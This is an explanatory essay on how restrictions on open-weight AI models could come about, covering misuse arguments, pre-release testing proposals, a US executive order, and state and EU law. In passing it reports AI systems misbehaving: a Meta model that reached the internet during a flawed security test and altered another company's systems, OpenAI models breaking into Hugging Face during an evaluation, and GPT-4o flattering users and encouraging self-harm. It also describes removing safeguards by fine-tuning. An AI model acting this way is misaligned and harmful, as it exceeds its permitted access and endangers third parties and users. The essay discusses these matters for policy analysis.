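# How restrictions on open-weight AI models could come about

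## What open-weight models are and what it means to restrict them

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Meta have all published models this way. Most people know AI through closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which they reach through an app or website that the developer can switch off. Once a model's weights are published, neither the developer nor a government can switch it off in the same way, which is why some people want limits on open release.

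A restriction is any measure that stops, delays, narrows or reverses public access to a model's weights, or limits who may host or use them. Governments can impose one by law. Investors can cause one by declining to fund models that the developer will give away, and developers can choose to stop publishing weights. The best-known argument for restriction concerns misuse, but a developer may also stop publishing because it has run short of money.

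### Weights and what people do with them

A language model turns one piece of text into another through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. In training, a program runs the model over trillions of words and word fragments, compares its prediction of the next one with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, in *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 27 billion weights, few enough to fit in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer.

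Running a model, or inference, means loading its weights onto chips and using them to compute an output from a new input. Anyone who has the weights can do this without contacting the developer. Few people own enough chips for the largest models, so many users rent chips or pay an inference provider, a company that sells access to models it runs on its own computers.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives legal drafting and work in under-resourced minority languages as typical uses. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Many versions can come from one family of models. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging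 Face, a leading website for sharing models.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires many of the other model's answers but none of its weights, so a developer cannot prevent it simply by keeping a model closed. 字母榜 reported that in mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic warned American policymakers that Chinese companies were distilling US models. That complaint is about how the Chinese models were made, and it would apply even if nobody misused them.

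### Between open and closed

Developers can choose how much access to give to their models. Bengio and colleagues put Google's Flamingo at the closed end of the range, since outsiders could not use it at all. Midjourney lets people use its image model through an application. Anthropic sells access to Claude through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, and OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 on OpenAI's own machines. In all these cases, the developer keeps the weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight models because the public can download their weights.

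Newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", which is a stricter term. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by one of the builders of the OLMo models, reserves it for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can repeat the work. OLMo meets that standard, but few prominent models do. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of its training data that the usual definition of open source requires. The distinction matters little for misuse, since a person needs only the weights to run or alter a model.

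### A release from funding to use

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and funders can ask how a free download will earn that money back. Investors have more power at this step than at any later one, because they can refuse to fund the model or make closed release a condition of funding. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear in the industry that cheap and capable open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the profit margins of the leading closed developers. Some developers don't depend on outside investors, though. Amazon, for example, can pay for a model with money from its other businesses. Governments can also fund models. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

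The next step is training, which takes large numbers of specialised chips. Governments can control who may buy these chips. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The developer chooses the training data, so it can leave out material it does not want the model to learn. Investors influence training mainly through the size of the budget.

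Once a model is trained, its developer decides whether to publish the weights. Publishing can serve the developer's own interests. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that published weights let other companies run the model on their own computers. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo, it cited customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. A government can intervene by requiring tests or permission before publication, and investors can press the company's management. Once the weights are public, the developer, the government and investors can no longer prevent the release.

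Companies start hosting an open-weight model within hours of its publication. A site such as Hugging Face stores the files for download, while inference providers load them and sell access. Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten and several other companies announced that they were offering Kimi K3 within about a day of its publication, 字母榜 reported. Customers can use Amazon's Ergo through the company's Bedrock service or download the weights from Hugging Face, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, by Cloutier and colleagues' account, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Companies of that size have known addresses and legal staff, so a government can give them orders. The developer can also bind them through its licence, and investors can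 decline to finance them.

At the final step somebody uses the model, perhaps on a private machine that no company monitors. Governments can still forbid particular uses and punish them afterwards, or bar public agencies and regulated firms from using a given model. The original developer can sue over a breach of its licence if it learns of one. It can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Its investors have almost no influence over this step.

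### The forms a restriction can take

The simplest form of restriction is a developer's decision not to release a model's weights. Meta kept its Muse Wonder models closed in October 2026, a few days before it published the weaker Muse Spark Open, as Lambert recounts in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). Developers are free to do this, and outsiders may never learn what they considered releasing.

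In a delayed release, customers can use a model before the public can download its weights. If the delay has no end date, the effect is the same as not releasing the weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its apps and API on 23 October 2026, and its Kimi website promised the full weights by 4 November, twelve days later. The weights appeared on Hugging Face as promised, TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, see a safety use for such a period, because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the model.

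A developer can also publish a weaker model than it could have built. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. In the company's tests of attacks on real software flaws, the published model succeeded at 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material, Constantin reports. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publication, which Lambert estimates lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point. Moonshot tried to remove a skill, while Meta tried to make the model decline to use one, a difference that matters once strangers can retrain the model.

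A restrictive licence leaves the files available but attaches conditions to their use. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model provided they keep the copyright and licence notice. Meta's Muse Spark Open has many more conditions. A company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta before it deploys the model, products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, and courts have not yet tested many terms of this kind. Such a licence can bring the developer money from large companies, but it is unlikely to deter criminals.

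A government might restrict hosting or use by forbidding inference providers to offer a model, or forbidding certain organisations to run it. The effect depends heavily on the model's size. Someone who loses access to a hosted copy of Kimi K3 would need a great many chips to run it themselves, whereas Qwen3.8-27B needs only a desktop machine.

Withdrawal is the attempt to reverse a release, either by taking down hosted copies or by removing every copy. The developer can delete its official copy, and a site like Hugging Face can take down the copies it stores. Removing every copy is harder because people have already saved the files and may have posted them elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues regard removal from the main platforms as a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to anyone determined. They know of no way to recall all existing copies.

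Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company returned all users to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Derived models are a further complication because an order that lists only the original model would miss them. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen, for example, keeps most of what the original learned but often has a new name.

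### The misuse argument

The misuse argument holds that a capable model should stay unpublished because its safeguards are removable, its use is invisible and its release is permanent. Safeguards are training or filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Put together from the work of Casper and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues, the argument has six premises:

1. The model can give substantial help to a person who wants to cause serious harm, for example by attacking computer systems or making a biological weapon.
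2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, by switching off the filters around the model and by fine-tuning the model itself.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with the model on their own machines, so nobody can detect a misuser and cut off access.
4. Nobody can recall the weights if a danger comes to light after publication.
5. Publication adds a substantial amount of harm to what existing models and other tools already make possible.
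6. The added harm outweighs the benefits of publication, such as independent research and access for people who could not afford to train a model.

If all six hold, the developer should not publish. Open-weight models generally have removable safeguards, unmonitored use and irreversible release, even when they are far too weak to hurt anybody, so these features cannot justify a restriction without a dangerous capability and some added harm. The conclusion also concerns only one developer's choice. Justifying a law requires the further claim that it would keep the model away from enough misusers to make up for its drawbacks, which is harder to defend when the weights are already public.

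A critic can accept most of the list and still reject the conclusion. The usual place to resist is the fifth premise, which concerns marginal risk: the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. As a formula,

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not.

The second term is the baseline, and the result depends heavily on which models it includes. For example, K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test, far above the 33.3% scored by Moonshot's earlier open model, Kimi K3, but below the 85.7% scored by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. By this measure, someone who could already download the DeepSeek model gains little from Moonshot's. Moonshot reasoned similarly when it cut the training data, saying that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do.

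Bengio and colleagues point out that judging releases like this one at a time lets small increases in harm accumulate. Suppose each new model raises expected harm by 5% over the one before, and everyone agrees that 5% is tolerable. After ten releases, expected harm has risen by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no one approved an increase of that size. A regulator could respond by fixing the baseline at a given date, but it would then have to decide how to treat models that add no expected harm compared with today but a lot compared with two years ago.

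### Who publishes the strongest open models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models, and the best from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Which of the two scores higher depends on the test. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi scored higher on eight of the nine public benchmarks, while Ergo scored higher on the company's private software tasks, by 65.4 to 58.6.

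Chinese developers also lead in the number of strong models. Before Meta and the American start-up Reflection announced new models in October, Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one. 凤凰网 reported that Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models also fill most of the top places in Hugging Face's popularity ranking. This lead limits what any one government can do. American law can directly restrict Amazon's decision to publish a model, but it can affect Moonshot's only indirectly, through the supply of chips and through the American companies that host and use the model afterwards.

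The main events since January 2025 are these:

- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1, which performs comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- August 2025: OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- June 2026: Anthropic takes two closed models offline after a US order, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.
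- 24 July 2026: Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others sign an open letter against premature limits on open weights.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.
- October 2026: Meta publishes Muse Spark Open.
- 4 November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- 1 December 2026: Amazon publishes Ergo.

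## The case for testing capable models before release, open or closed

Some of the people most worried about open-weight models want a safety test instead of a ban. Every sufficiently capable model would have to pass the test before release, whether its developer plans to publish the weights or sell access. Developers could still publish the weights if the model passed, but not otherwise. Supporters don't have to prove in advance that open models are dangerous, because the test is supposed to show whether each one is.

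### Amodei's two fears and three measures

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for testing capable models before release in a statement the company published in late July 2026. At the time, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed the July open letter against restrictions, and Anthropic had become the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei answered that the company had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

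His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Open release has little to do with this, since the most dangerous model, he writes, may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open weights may raise these risks, for the reasons in the misuse argument. He still opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

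Amodei supports three measures:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and it should stop the smuggling of chips.
- **Distillation.** It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which in his view lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the best American models despite having fewer chips.
- **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

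Only the testing measure rests mainly on the misuse argument. Amodei supports controls on chips and distillation mainly because of rivalry between states, though they would probably also reduce the supply of strong open-weight models, since Chinese developers publish most of them. A crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations of its products. Someone who distrusts the company's motives can discount that measure and still find the argument for testing sound.

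The signatories of the open letter claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence could take years even if everything went well. He wants rigorous testing to settle such questions. Tests can show what a model can do, but people will still have to judge from the results whether it would help defenders or attackers more.

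### Why developers' own tests may not be enough

Developers already test their models, but they set their own standards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares two models from the first half of 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company can publish a model about as capable as one that another company treats as hazardous. It doesn't show that R1 was dangerous, because, as *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges, general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

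Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes set common risk thresholds and that developers open their models in proportion to demonstrated safety. A developer might demonstrate safety with a safety case, a structured argument that supports precise claims about a model's safety with evidence. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them its weights.

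This proposal differs from Amodei's in who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would open an advanced model only if there were credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, would have the government block a model after determining that it presents unacceptable risks. If the tests were inconclusive, the model would stay closed under Özcan and colleagues' rule, but its release would probably go ahead under Amodei's.

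Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues more simply in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that any good reason to review closed models is also a reason to review open ones. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. An outside testing company's mistake in setting up a security test let the model reach the internet, and it then altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing that version from the same tests merely because the public could download it. Nobody was misusing Muse Spark 1.1 when this happened, so his case for testing would hold even if misuse turned out to be rare.

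### Testing a model without its safeguards

Many people think reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards, sometimes within minutes, and criminals would then use an altered version that evaluators never approved. MacCarthy gives an example from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, though the method it gave would not necessarily work.

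MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. This is only partly convincing, because neither method gives outsiders permanent, unobserved control of the original model. Customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect the training data and close their accounts. Distillation produces a separate and usually weaker model.

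A better reply is to test a modified copy of the model. Before publication, evaluators would fine-tune the copy until it no longer refused harmful requests. They could also train it on material about hacking or virology and connect it to the software an attacker would use. Then they would estimate the copy's marginal risk. If that risk is small, the safeguards hardly matter. OpenAI tested modified copies this way before it published gpt-oss in 2025, so the method is practical.

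*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such access as an advantage that evaluators can have over attackers. With a closed model, evaluators can test a more dangerous version than any that customers can use, which leaves some margin for error. That margin mostly disappears when the developer publishes the weights, because attackers can then make the same changes and keep trying for years. According to the same paper, it is extremely likely that current evaluations will miss important threats or fail to bring out everything a model can do. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one, and a mistaken pass is harder to correct.

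Rapid development and rising computing costs are also leaving evaluators short of time and money just as models become harder to measure, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testing can itself cause harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety evaluation in July 2026. Evaluators who remove a model's safeguards and train it to attack would need especially secure facilities.

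### How the American review works

The US government has built a review for capable models, although a narrower one than Amodei wants. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. In section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave officials 60 days to set up this process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the US electronic spying agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark. It measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and they set the score at which a model needs special attention.
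2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it has, it becomes a covered frontier model.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

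Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days of access, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, although Amodei expects attackers to have the greatest advantage in biology. The choice of decision-maker is also unusual. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision, although a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology could have been given that role.

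Developers cannot refuse the label, even though they can refuse to hand over a model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that the NSA makes its decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Officials need to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The NSA could in principle run its benchmark on any published open-weight model without asking permission, because anyone can download the weights.

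### Why open models were left out

On 4 August 2026 White House staff showed AI companies the framework they had written under the order. They defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. They excluded open models and stated explicitly that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. During a review, a company would have to keep its model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its employees' access. Officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and they did not plan to publish the framework.

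MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign aimed to stop export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the August meeting. On this account, the proposed restrictions were a response to copying and had little to do with the misuse argument, which did not prevent the exclusion. MacCarthy thinks the campaigners were right to oppose a ban but went too far when open models were left out of review altogether.

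Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open models. On 13 August, MacCarthy still described open models as excluded. Because the framework is secret, the administration could change its scope without the public knowing.

Excluding open models from government review is hard to defend on grounds of misuse, because nobody can recall them after a mistake, whereas a developer can still switch off a closed model. Nothing practical prevents the government from reviewing an open model in the month before publication, when the developer still holds the only copies. But a voluntary American review of models published abroad depends on the cooperation of companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

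Open developers may not benefit from being excluded. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some people in the industry thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer hurdles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

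### How a voluntary review could stop a release

Even if officials extended the framework to open models, a developer could decline to take part and publish anyway. To block a release, the government would need additional power, which it could get in several ways.

Export control is the most direct route to restricting open weights. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers note that the clause against licensing does not mention export controls and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. The government already tried to control the export of certain model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. Publishing weights makes them available in every country, so an export ban would amount to a ban on open release. Export rules currently exempt technology that is freely available to the public, so officials would probably have to change that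 exemption first.

The government can also pressure companies case by case. In the same month as the executive order, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this episode with the order's voluntary approach. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate have reason to fear export controls or some other intervention. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

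Congress could also make the review mandatory. The law firm Skadden told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The Congressional Research Service lists gaps that might lead legislators to do so: major developers might decline to participate, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. One bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership.

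### What Amodei would have Congress do

Anthropic published its own legislative proposal in June 2026. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties tied to their global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei compares this approach to aircraft regulation and writes that the government should have a dangerous model's release "blocked or reversed", though an open-weight release can't be reliably reversed.

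The June proposal would also exempt some open developers. Anthropic (2026) limits the rules to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that gave its model away, earned little and spent less than $1 billion a year could publish a model above the computing threshold without any test. That fits poorly with Amodei's demand a month later for tests of all sufficiently capable models, though Anthropic does say that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

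By November, Amodei (2026) had outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of these depends on whether a developer publishes its weights. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry, reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests and that the government could stop a training run as well as a release. To pace the frontier, Amodei now favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

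Such a rule could burden open models more than closed ones even if legislators never mentioned openness. A closed developer can limit the risk from a dangerous capability with filters, monitoring and protection against theft of the weights. An open developer gives up most of those protections when it publishes the weights. Above some level of capability, it might be unable to release a model openly under the rule unless it removed the dangerous capability or found safeguards that survive retraining. The effect on open models would therefore depend largely on whether regulators assessed a model under its developer's control or as anyone could use it after release.

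Anthropic's approach would make testing easier for some open developers. According to an X post preserved by The Code, the company advised the government to test frontier models more strictly than those behind the frontier, which the post says would help challengers, including open-weight ones. Even the best open models trail the best closed ones, so most might face only the lighter tests. However, a closed model of similar ability may have passed its tests earlier because of protections that an open release would lack.

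Amodei argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Under that rule, an open developer whose model had passed every test could still be sued over what strangers did with it. He also wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules than Congress in most areas.

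### If an open model fails

A closed developer whose model fails a test can often keep the model and change the conditions of access, for example by adding filters, refusing certain requests or selling only to vetted customers. These remedies are of little use to a developer that intends to publish its model's weights. It could instead remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model, as Moonshot did in part with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or publish a weaker model. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer.

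If none of this worked, the developer would have to keep the weights private or share them only with vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models might eventually become too capable to release safely at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. An initially neutral testing rule would then permanently limit open release at the frontier.

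MacCarthy wants to ban every model that fails testing, including foreign models that are already public. He argues that the ban could be enforced because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run models on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He adds that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals still obtain them. For services beyond American jurisdiction, he proposes cooperating with China and requiring safety testing for access to the US market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to comply.

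Like any limit on hosting, such a ban would work better for very large models than for those that fit on a desktop computer. Amodei's objection to banning Chinese models also partly applies, because legitimate companies would obey while determined attackers looked for copies elsewhere. But he agrees with MacCarthy that testing has to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

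### Earlier proposals

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, considered similar ideas. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its report, compares restricting open weights, monitoring their risks, and accepting or promoting openness. The possible restrictions included bans on wide distribution, export controls and a compulsory staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually as it studies the effects.

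NTIA saw that restrictions might keep dangerous tools from attackers and rival states, but could also slow safety research, drive investment abroad and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters raised free-speech objections. A size threshold could miss real harms, since people were already making sexual abuse images with models well below the 10 billion parameters (weights) that the government used to define its category. NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights yet, but monitor them by collecting and assessing evidence, and keep the ability to restrict particular models later. Amodei would replace this monitoring with a compulsory decision on each capable model before release.

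California's legislature came closer to such a rule in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they controlled.

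Developers of open models objected mainly to the bill's treatment of altered copies. The original developer would have kept responsibilities for versions that other people fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a separate computing threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

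### What California and New York require now

Stricter state bills of this kind have failed, while more modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill but warned that some powerful models might fall below the computing threshold.

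The statute does not exempt open weights. It treats a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes putting the weights online. Before deploying a model, a developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments and disclose any part that outside evaluators played. It must also publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, as eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains, though an open developer can report only the incidents it learns about.

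California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a large developer's framework ruled out releasing the weights of a model above some danger level, releasing them anyway would break the law. SB 53 does not require developers to pass an independent test or let the state forbid publication, so it would not limit a developer that had made no such promise.

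New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Developers will still be able to publish a model's weights without the state's permission.

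## European law: lighter duties for open models and the power to withdraw them

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a model taken off the European market after its weights are published, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing them. The Act applies to anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, even free of charge. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes developers based outside the EU.

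The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the rules. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low enough that a model with a billion parameters can reach it.

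### What an open developer is spared

Providers of open models have lighter duties under Articles 53 and 54 of the Act, unless their models fall in the systemic-risk category, which covers the most capable ones.

| Duty | Qualifying open model | Other general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
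| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models can help research and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. Weights reveal little about the training data, so developers must still meet the two duties concerning that data. Neither reason implies that open models are safe, so the exemption does not cover the Act's safety duties.

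The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law delayed the rules for many high-risk AI systems and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Article 53 or Article 93, which contains the power to withdraw a model.

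### Which licences qualify

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid particular dangerous uses, if the limits are proportionate and don't single out certain users. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires large users to obtain a separate commercial licence.

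DeepSeek's MIT licence should pass this test. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably fails, because large companies need a separate agreement. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the commercial terms as "limited". Meta would then have to provide the full documentation for this model even if it carried no systemic risk. Meta's smaller Glimmer model, published in August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, is more likely to qualify for the exemption.

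### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Article 51 classes a model as systemic-risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The European Commission states the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them, its active parameters, on each token. The smaller number gives the better estimate, since the calculation is meant to count the operations a computer actually performs. If Meta trained the model on 40 trillion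 tokens, the result would be:

6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵

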